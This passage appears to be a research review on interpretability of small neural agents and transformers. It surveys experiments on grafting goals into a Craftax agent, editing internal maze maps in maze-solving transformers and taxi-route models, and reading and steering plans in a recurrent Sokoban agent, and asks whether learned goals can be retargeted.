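*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, the fuller version of the study, lists twelve new rewards: four for hunting a kind of creature, four for gathering a material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Bush ran the grafted agents for 1,000 episodes under each reward. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fully retrained one.

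The weights involved are at least partly specific to the goal. When Bush retrained the agent for the same reward with five different random seeds, the sets of most-changed weights overlapped significantly. Five random sets of 25,000 weights out of 5 million would have practically no weight in common. The sets for related goals, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped. When Bush grafted the weights for two goals at once, averaging any that both sets shared, the agent pursued both goals in most cases.

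The method changes few weights partly because it penalizes widespread changes. The result is still informative, because the method can only find a small change that works if one exists.

Grafting is a weaker form of control than Wentworth had in mind, because someone first has to train the agent on the new goal, which already produces an agent that pursues it. The graft adds knowledge of where the change is and a way to combine changes.

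Bush suggests that the grafted weights might evaluate how attractive each action is for a particular goal, or might be closer to shards, in which case retraining the agent to gather coal only strengthens coal-gathering heuristics it already had. Bush thinks evaluation based on long-term planning is unlikely, and concludes that the agent has at least partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-range reasoning. Each set of weights is specific to a particular goal, and Bush found no common set that could be given an arbitrary goal.

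This conclusion seems right about the agent's reflexes but less certain about its reasoning. Making a torch takes wood, coal and a crafting table, so the grafted agent can evidently complete tasks with several stages. But the original agent had already learned these stages, and a chain of reflexes could link them. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page calls this implicit goal-directedness, in which an agent reliably brings about certain states without representing them as goals. The experiments would not have detected a planner that stored its goals in a form the probes could not read.

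Long-range behaviour may also depend on what the game requires. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* extends Craftax into a 96×96 world called ForageWorld, where food grows only in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats, then slowly refill. Remembering where the patches are is far more useful there than reacting to what is in view.

Bush measured how much reward the grafted agents earned under the new rewards, which doesn't show how far they gave up their old goals. Brown and Young found that early goals persisted in their maze agents, which gives some reason to expect that old goals remain after editing. Agents whose two training objects had more distinct features also pursued a wider range of objects later. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Editing in a new goal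 may therefore produce an agent with both the old and new goals, and the balance between them may depend on the agent's history.

### An agent that has to infer the goal

Steering by activations worked much better in another sequence model. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in a particular order. Some experts moved through a grid world and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not include the experts' goals.

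In the grid world, linear probes could decode the expert's current subgoal from the network's activations, most clearly from the middle layers onwards. The probes became more confident as the expert's behaviour gave more evidence of where it was heading.

To steer the networks, the researchers trained one small controller for each subgoal and left the network's own weights fixed. At every step, the controller changes the activations *e* at one depth to

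*e* + *Ue*,

where *U* is a matrix learned for that subgoal. A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the network is doing, while *Ue* depends on the current activations. By switching the controllers on in the right order, the researchers got the networks to complete longer sequences of subgoals than those in training, in new orders, with a high success rate.

The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal was still easy to read near the end. This suggests that steering can fail despite accurate probes because a probe can find information in places where changing it has less effect, though the Craftax agent may have failed for another reason.

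The difference may come from how the networks were trained. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their networks to imitate experts who acted differently in the same surroundings because they had different goals. To predict the next action, the networks had to track the goal separately from the scene. The Craftax agent always had the same reward, and the observation usually made its next step obvious, so it had much less need to represent its goal separately.

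### What this means for the cheese edit

The maze agent resembles the Craftax agent in this respect. Its reward never changed, and the image always showed where the cheese was. Locating the cheese helped the agent earn reward during training, but also storing the fact that cheese was its goal would have helped very little. This supports the view that editing channel 55 changes where the agent perceives the cheese to be.

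The Heist study also raises a doubt about whether the cheese-tracking channels respond only to cheese. The researcher contrasts them with the shared channels in Heist and suggests that networks may represent goals differently when they have several. But the maze agent never saw another object to collect, so its channels may respond to almost anything that stands out in a corridor. Drawing a key or a gem into the maze image and checking whether the eleven channels respond would help to settle this.

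None of these experiments gave an agent a kind of goal that its training had not covered. The Heist edits switched between objects that the agent already collected, the grafts needed training on the new reward, and the controllers rearranged familiar subgoals. The studies mostly provide evidence for a goal variable, one of the three properties that "retargetable" can refer to, and they leave generality unproven.

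These results also leave open whether the agent compares possible futures, but the Heist agent offers an easy next test. Someone could put the green key at the end of a long branch that starts in the wrong direction, add 4.8 to conv4a, and see which way the agent turns at the fork. The edit doesn't specify the key's location or a route to it, so a correct turn would show that the network can work out the way to a newly selected target.

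## What do maze-solving transformers represent?

The edits so far have changed where an agent goes or which object it collects, but not which walls the network takes into account when it picks a route. That last kind of edit is possible in transformers trained to solve mazes, because they receive each maze as a written list of connections between cells. Each connection is a separate item in the input, so researchers can look for it inside the network, switch it on or off, and see whether the route changes to match.

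Here is a 3×3 maze in this form, with letters for the cells:

```
A - B - C
|   |   |
D   E   F
|   |   |
G   H   I

Connections:  E-H ; B-A ; F-I ; C-B ; D-G ; B-E ; A-D ; F-C ;
Start:        G
Target:       I
Path:         G D A B C F I
```

The real inputs use coordinates such as (0,1), with markers around each part. Each cell, connector and semicolon is one token, the unit of text that a transformer processes, so a connection takes four tokens. The connections are listed in random order. The list leaves out walls because a wall is just a missing connection.

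The network trains on millions of solved mazes, without any reward, and learns to predict each cell of the path from everything before it in the input. To solve a new maze, it outputs the most likely next cell, adds that cell to the input and repeats. Any cell can be the target, and only its position in the input identifies it, so these networks have more need than the cheese agent to represent the target separately from the rest of the maze.

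For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from those with high weights.

### Reading a maze from a single token

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied two of these networks. The smaller one, "hallway", has 1.2 million parameters and learned from mazes without forks. The larger one, "jirpy", has 9.6 million parameters and learned from mazes with many forks. The researchers tested both on new mazes that have forks but no loops:

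| Share of mazes in which | Hallway, 6×6 | Jirpy, 6×6 | Jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the path is exactly right | 24.2% | 82.4% | 29.3% |
| the path never crosses a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% | 29.7% |
| the path reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| the first step is right | 67.2% | 86.7% | 60.2% |

These networks can write impossible steps, and often do. In 7×7 mazes, which are larger than the dense mazes it was trained on, jirpy nearly always reaches the target but usually goes through a wall. If someone changed the target inside jirpy and its path then ended at the new one, that alone would be little evidence of how it finds routes.

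To test whether jirpy represents the walls, the researchers trained linear probes on its activations at a single token, the marker just before the path begins. Each probe predicts whether one side of one cell has a wall. The probes worked best at the second layer, where they were right more than 90% of the time on average over 15,000 mazes.

Part of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there. A fully connected 6×6 maze without loops has 144 cell sides, of which 24 are outer walls and 70 are open. Guessing "wall" for every outer side and "open" for every inner side would be right for 94 of the 144, or 65%. The probes clearly do better, but at 90% they would still get about 14 sides wrong, all of them inside the maze, and a single wrong wall can change the route. So the token contains a good approximation of the maze, at least in a form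 that a linear probe can read.

The researchers did not test whether jirpy uses this map. The best networks in their sweep had readable maps, although some networks did well without one. Jirpy's map became more readable during the same periods of training when its performance improved most.

The researchers also looked at individual attention heads in hallway. One head in its last layer, which they call an adjacency head, attends almost entirely to cells one step along an open passage from the current cell. A head in an earlier layer attends to the marker just after the target, and they suspect this head helps later heads find the target. Hallway never developed a clear linear map, so they do not connect these heads to the map in jirpy.

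### Where two better networks store the connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two larger networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ in how they represent a token's position in the input. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

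In both networks, heads in the first layer gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. From the semicolon, they attend to the two connected cells, which are one and three tokens back. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, as do three of Stan's eight. If the maze's cells are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads attends mostly to the dark cells and another to the light ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together these heads pick up both cells in every connection.

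To find the connections without assuming how they were represented, the researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not change the networks' behaviour. To find out which features represented which connection, they trained decision trees to predict whether a particular connection had just appeared, using the features at a semicolon.

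Terry has a single feature for almost every connection. Stan uses two at a time, one for the particular connection and a general one that appears at semicolons. Spies and colleagues suggest that this pairing is why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. A probe finds one direction in the activations, and in a network like Stan, changing the activations along that direction would also disturb the general feature.

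Evidence from the attention heads and the autoencoder pointed to the same representation. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average output on mazes without a given connection, the autoencoder features for that connection changed. In Stan, the effect followed the same chessboard pattern.

### Adding and removing connections

To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value seen in a small set of examples. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the input has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 mazes and counted it as a success if the network then acted as the altered maze required.

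Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases for Stan. Removing one never worked, but this isn't evidence about whether Stan uses the feature. If a maze has no loops, removing a connection on the route cuts off the target, so the test has to start from a maze with an extra connection. That makes the list of connections longer than any in Stan's training data. Stan has no trained position vectors for the additional tokens, so it fails even without an edit. Terry can handle longer lists because it uses rotary encoding.

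Stan's successes are more interesting for the same reason. Stan fails when the input includes the extra connection, but sometimes finds a sensible new route when the connection is switched on inside the network, where it takes up no additional tokens. Stan's method for finding routes is therefore more general than its method for reading mazes.

Overall, adding connections was more effective than removing them. The evidence for this difference comes from Terry, since an effect of removal could not be shown in Stan. Spies and colleagues plot Terry's success rates but don't state them in the text. They suggest that transformers rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The edits also differ in strength, because adding writes a connection at every semicolon, which can mean dozens of copies, while removing changes little except at the one semicolon where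 the feature was active. The two cells of a removed connection also remain in the input, so later layers may still use them, much as the real cheese stayed in the image when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55.

### What a change of map can show

Editing the cheese channels can send the mouse somewhere new, but the walls stay the same, so a rule of heading roughly towards a marked place could explain many of the successes. A map edit changes the network's internal representation of the maze's connections and keeps the target where it is. If the path changes to suit the new connections, the network must be using that representation to choose its steps, because the written list still describes the old maze.

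How much this shows about planning depends on where the path changes. In the 3×3 maze, if the target is H, adding a connection between D and E shortens the route from G-D-A-B-E-H to G-D-E-H. But E is also in the direction of H, so a network that stepped through any opening towards the target would also take the shorter route.

A more demanding edit would keep the target at I, remove C–F and add E–F. The network should then go down from B, although B's own connections haven't changed. Spies and colleagues changed one connection at a time, and their success rates don't distinguish detours that begin at the edited connection from ones that begin earlier.

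Their edits do have one advantage over tests in Procgen's mazes. The start and the target are already connected, so a new connection can change the route only by creating a loop, and dead-end filling cannot identify the shorter way around a loop. Consistent success would therefore be evidence that the network uses a procedure that takes length into account. Stan's 35% is too low to be such evidence, because a network that filled dead ends and then guessed could do as well.

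Stan and Terry must use more than the target's direction, since they solve nearly all ordinary mazes, including ones where the route first leads away from the target. Together with the map edits, this is good evidence that they compute routes from their internal maps, but it doesn't show what kind of computation they use.

### Do language models build maps of mazes?

Stan and Terry trained on nothing but mazes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave mazes to four general language models, either as a list of connections or as a grid of characters. They reasoned that a model with a real map should do about equally well with both. When they asked the models to reason step by step, most did much better with the list:

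| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Without the instruction to reason, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes in either format. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use format-specific methods. But the scoring may be too strict. The mazes contain loops, and answers had to match the reference path exactly, so an equally short path could be marked wrong. Newer models have since surpassed all four, three of which were their makers' smaller models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

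More importantly, a model that fails to turn a character grid into a map could still build a good map from a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have only behavioural evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside GPT-OSS-20B as the model moves through text grids one step at a time.

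The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small nonlinear network was about 70% to 76% accurate. A linear probe was only 39% accurate on 11×11 grids, far worse than the linear probes on jirpy. The decoded maps were blurred. They usually showed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but were less reliable for walls.

The researchers then compared the model's mistakes with its own map, as decoded by the probes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This could mean that the model often acts sensibly on a faulty map, but some of the map's apparent errors may be errors in the probes. Over all moves, the real grids explain the model's behaviour better than the decoded maps do, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grids and 82.5% on the decoded maps. The model must therefore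 have information about the grid that the probes miss.

The model was least accurate in the grids most like Procgen's mazes, which have as many walls as possible and no loops. Only two-thirds of its moves in those grids were optimal. Like the Procgen agents, the model also sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

After the model had reasoned about its next move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. That decoder also predicted the first five moves correctly in about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence that the model has a vague plan.

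### Has anyone moved the target?

The team behind the maze transformers had this experiment in mind from the start. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) described changing a network's internal goal as a particularly exciting long-term experiment. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a later Unsearch AI proposal from the same line of work, still lists it as a future project. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a target edit in Stan, Terry or the earlier networks.

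Arghal and colleagues tried something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, copying activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere into the original run. Copying them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at all layers always did. The second result is weaker than it sounds because replacing the activations for the whole grid at every layer is hardly different from changing the input. The later computation receives almost exactly what it would receive from the other grid.

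The closest thing to a successful target edit comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examines a transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The transformer's input gives the origin, the destination and the turns taken so far, but no map, so it has to learn the streets during training. Earlier researchers had concluded from its illegal turns that its internal map was incoherent.

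Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. When they moved the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes. Random position edits of the same kind led to that turn in only 8%. Most of the illegal turns happened because the network misrepresented the taxi's position on an otherwise accurate map.

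The network also has what they call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing at every move, the taxi travelled that way for up to 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the taxi often missed its destination:

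| Shortest distance to destination | Reached with compass | Reached without compass |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% |

This network has a detailed map and a goal variable that researchers can edit, but it seems to find its way mainly by choosing legal turns in roughly the right direction. That is close to a narrow rule, which works in Manhattan, where a driver who keeps heading towards the destination will usually get there, but would fail in the 3×3 maze on the way from G to I. An accurate map that affects behaviour therefore does not show that a network plans routes on it. For Stan and Terry, the stronger evidence of planning is that they can solve mazes where the target's direction is misleading.

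### How a transformer can find the route

Nobody appears to have worked out how Stan and Terry compute the next step from their stored connections. Researchers understand much better how a transformer solves a closely related task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. As with the maze transformers, the input lists the edges in random order. Each edge points away from the root. The network writes the correct path from the root to a given goal for 99.7% of new trees.

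Its first layer gathers each edge at a single token, much as Stan and Terry do with connections. It also copies the goal to the current position. Each later layer can then move one step back from the goal. Suppose the 3×3 maze is a tree with its root at A and the goal at I. The network looks up which node leads to I and finds F, then C, then B. B is directly below A in the tree, so it is the next step.

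Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by resampling. They replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the point the head should have reached. For paths of up to five steps, the replacement barely changed the network's performance.

The five remaining layers can cover at most five steps this way. For longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes at the same time, storing the partial paths at other tokens and joining them later. If that also fails, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the nodes below the current one are dead ends.

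This procedure can reach any goal in the tree, so it is more general than a sense of direction, but it does not compare possible futures. Every node except the root has exactly one edge leading into it, so a network working backwards has only one path to follow. Mazes are harder because their passages work in both directions. Going back from I, the network would reach B and could then continue to either A or E.

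Routes in mazes can also be much longer. In one 6×6 example from tilmanr and colleagues, the target would be five steps from the start on an open grid, but it is 23 steps away through the maze. A six-layer network that moved back one step per layer would cover only six of those steps.

Depth alone doesn't rule out a more thorough method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which points are connected as long as the shortest path between any two is at most 3^*L* steps. Each layer can triple the distance covered by combining shorter paths. Four layers would cover 81 steps, more than the 48 in the longest possible route through a 7×7 maze. But if too many of the training examples exceed the 3^*L* limit, the network instead learns a cruder rule based on how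 many neighbours each point has.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for a network that explores a graph step by step. Two layers are enough for the basic procedure, and each additional layer can double how far the network looks ahead before it moves. These proofs show what transformers can do, but the second paper notes that large trained models seem to search only approximately, using heuristics.

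Some transformers avoid the problem by learning one fixed graph. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, build on an account in which the network gives each possible next node *v* the score

*A*(*i*, *v*) + *R*(*t*, *v*),

where *i* is the current node and *t* the target. *A* is 1 if an edge leads from *i* to *v*, and *R* is 1 if *v* can reach *t*. A node that passes both tests scores 2 and wins. Changing the target changes which values of *R* the network looks up, so this network would be easy to retarget even though it compares no routes. The rule needs one-way edges, however. In a connected maze, every cell can reach the target if the mouse is allowed to turn back, so *R* would be 1 everywhere and couldn't help at a fork.

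Feng and colleagues were mainly interested in another weakness, which jirpy's jumps through walls also illustrate. A network trained only on correct paths may not detect its own illegal steps. They trained networks to write a special token after such a step, which triggers a separate program to discard the attempt and start again. This made the networks more reliable on graphs and mazes.

Experiments on other maze solvers have given mixed results about how far their computations extend. In *One Model, Two Roles* (2026), a recurrent transformer uses the same weights in two roles, one of which attends mostly to nearby cells and the other more broadly. With the local role restricted to a 5×5 window around each cell, the network solved only 1.6% of mazes completely, although it still got many individual cells right. Blocking its access to nearby cells also reduced the success rate almost to zero,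 so the network evidently needs both local and distant information.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) found less sign of planning in transformers that learn the layout of a new environment from their own recent experience. These networks also have to reach a goal, in open grids or tree-shaped mazes. If they planned by stepping through the places between their position and the goal, deleting their memories of those places should disrupt their choice of move. The paper found no sign that the networks relied on a path through those places, even when they reached the goal.

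## Has a learned planner been found in a similar network?

Researchers have found something much closer to a planner in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Like the maze agent, this network is convolutional, takes the whole board as input and was trained by reinforcement learning. It has no built-in planner or model of the game.

Here is a small level, with # for walls:

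```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# P A B C D #
# # # E # # #
# # # F # # #
# # # G # # #
# # # T # # #
# # # # # # #
```

The player starts at P, the only box is on A, and the target is T. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull it or push two boxes at once. The solution is to push the box right to B, walk round above it and push it down four times. Pushing it right twice more from B would put it on D, in a corner. The player could never get behind it again and the level would be lost, whereas a wrong turn in the cheese maze only wastes time.

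The agent trained on levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 board. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, it earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 at each step, and the episode ends after 120 steps.

### What recurrence adds

The core of the Sokoban agent is three convolutional layers with a memory. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one position per square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. Nine layers is fewer than the maze agent's 15 convolutions, but the Sokoban agent, unlike the maze agent, carries its memory from one move to the next, so after five moves its computation has gone through 45 layers.

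The network also uses the same weights at every tick, so if it learns a rule that extends a route by one square, it can apply that rule repeatedly, which the maze agent can't do.

### Reading a plan from the network

Thomas Bush, who later ran the Craftax study, and four colleagues looked for plans inside this agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent solved 97.3% of new levels. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

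They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". A probe's only input is the 32 activations at that square in one layer.

In the second layer, the probes for box pushes had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. (F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that are predicted; 1 is perfect.) Probes on the raw image of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This comparison is a little unfair because one square of the image doesn't show where a box will go, but probes on a 3×3 patch of the image still reached only about 0.4. The network must therefore have computed the future pushes and stored them at the squares where they will happen.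 Probes on the Craftax agent gave no such evidence.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next actions, such as left, left, up. Probes trained on the activations predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes trained on the image. The agent's plan seems to represent where it will make each move, but not when.

By decoding this map at every tick, the researchers could watch plans form. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box through a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old plan. The decoded map showed routes from boxes to targets even in levels with no player. These are selected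 examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed, so they show that plans can change in this way but not how often they do.

### Changing the plan

The researchers tested whether the plans affect behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the first square of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

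| Edited layer | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit gives only the start of the long route, so the agent has to work out the rest. The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so some of the effect in the first two layers may come from merely disturbing the short route.

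Edits worked less reliably in harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and edited its plans in levels that it couldn't solve greedily. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, and often failed when the new push would have got the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if at least one of the three other directions worked. Edits to the player's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

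### What the agent does with extra time

If the agent has to stand still at the start of a level, it receives the same image several times and can keep computing before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

As with recurrent maze solvers, this gain alone is weak evidence of search. Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a point but permanently closes the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long and three steps when it was 14. Decoded plans from the longest corridors show a route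 growing back from the far end. When the route reaches the entrance, the plan for the first box changes.

In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The researchers then ran it without thinking steps but edited its plan to include the player stepping into the corridor, and the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed. This is the best evidence that thinking steps help by extending the plan, because adding the missing piece directly has the same effect.

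The agent also gives itself time to plan, often by walking in a loop before it touches a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during these loops than at other times. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that half of the loops begin within about the first four steps. When the researchers trained an agent with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, it spent more of its loop time waiting, but the total number of steps in loops stayed the same. The delay therefore seems to matter more than the walking. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the network as greedy by default and thinking time as the remedy.

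### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of that process by examining the channels and weights directly. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 store the paths of boxes or the player, and the researchers call these path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square if they happen at different times.

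To check these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current image. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

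The network builds a route in five main ways:

1. It puts positive values next to boxes and targets, which start routes at both ends.
2. Its weights copy a value to the next square along the same direction. They extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights add turns, so routes go straight on where they can.
3. It puts negative values where a push would run into an obstacle.
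4. The weights that extend a route also spread these negative values along it, which erases the last steps and lets another route form.
5. Different directions suppress each other at the same square, and the strongest one wins.

The level at the start of this section can illustrate a simplified version of the process, with one square per round and no exact values. "Right at B" means a push from B to C.

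| Round | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | G |
| 2 | A, B | F, G |
| 3 | A, B, C | E, F, G |
| 4 | A, B, C, with a negative value at D | E, F, G |
| 5 | A, B | E, F, G |
| 6 | A | B, E, F, G |

The route from the box continues straight towards D, and the route from the target comes up the corridor. In round 4 the route from the target reaches B, but "right" is already strong there and suppresses "down". At D, a push to the right would hit the wall, so the value there is negative. This negative value cancels "right" at C and then at B. "Down" can then replace "right" at B, and the two halves join into the correct solution. The push from A survives because it leads into the new turn.

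The researchers observed this in a 20×20 level. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network stopped backtracking and drew its route straight through the wall. They then repeated the edit in 512 levels, at points where a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store later moves, and in 48.9% for the other channels, where negative values also serve other purposes.

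Their account also predicts how to fix the network's failure on large boards, which happens because values fade as a route gets longer. The original network solves a zigzag level at sizes up to 15×15. After the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it solved the level at sizes up to 25×25. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

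### Is it a search?

The Sokoban agent generates more than one course of action. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appear in the path channels, and within two steps one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed. Researchers have no comparable evidence from the maze agent, such as a rejected option they can see or a mechanism for rejecting it that they can switch off.

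The network compares routes more crudely. A planner that minimised steps would choose the shorter of two routes. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It seems to favour whichever route connects sooner or more strongly, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at a limited speed.

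In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. They hadn't found it holding several plans at once or estimating each plan's value. The path channels are evidence that it does hold several plans at once, but only partial evidence that it estimates their value. The values in these channels help the agent choose between routes, and obstacles lower them, but they don't measure how much reward a route would earn. The later study nevertheless calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

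"Planner" seems to me the safer word. The Sokoban agent builds routes, rejects some because of where they lead, and acts on the result, which is more than dead-end filling does. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the maze solver that led to this research, whose mazes each had only one correct path. But the Sokoban agent has no general way to score a plan. Moving the player by one square can change which route it picks for no good reason, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

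### Why Sokoban might favour planning

Bush and colleagues leave open which features of a task or a network lead to planning, so any comparison with the maze agent is inference. The most obvious difference is that mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent. Time also matters more, because Bush and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.97, which means a 20-step detour reduces the value of a later reward by 46%. With the maze agent's factor of 0.999, the same detour reduces it by 2%.

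The consequences of a push can also appear much later. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In the maze, an agent can do fairly well by heading for the top right and looking for the cheese once it is close.

Recurrence probably helps, but may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with no recurrence, built from 24 residual blocks much like the maze agent's. Its box plans became more accurate up to about the tenth block and its plans for the player up to about the sixteenth, so each block may play the same role as a tick. This network has 48 convolutions for an 8×8 board and never shrinks its grids, so it has far more room to extend a route than the maze agent does.

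Recurrence also doesn't guarantee the same kind of plan. The researchers trained the recurrent design on a small version of Pac-Man and found little sign of a plan for the rest of the episode, but they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. A longer plan might soon be useless because ghosts chase the player. Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that the task affects planning at least as much as the network's memory does.

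### Could anyone give this planner a new goal?

The edits described so far change the route but not the goal, since the boxes still end up on the real targets. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush says the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that the planner is built from Sokoban's own moves. Its routes run from boxes to targets through pushes in four directions, and it has no obvious input for a goal such as keeping two boxes apart.

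Moving a target inside the network looks more feasible. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, so someone could erase one target in those channels, mark an empty square instead, and see whether the network extends a route backward from that square and the player delivers a box to it. This would be the counterpart of the edit to channel 55, and researchers could also watch the new route form. *Pacing Outside the Box* lists modifying the goals of such networks as a long-term aim, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an attempt on this agent.
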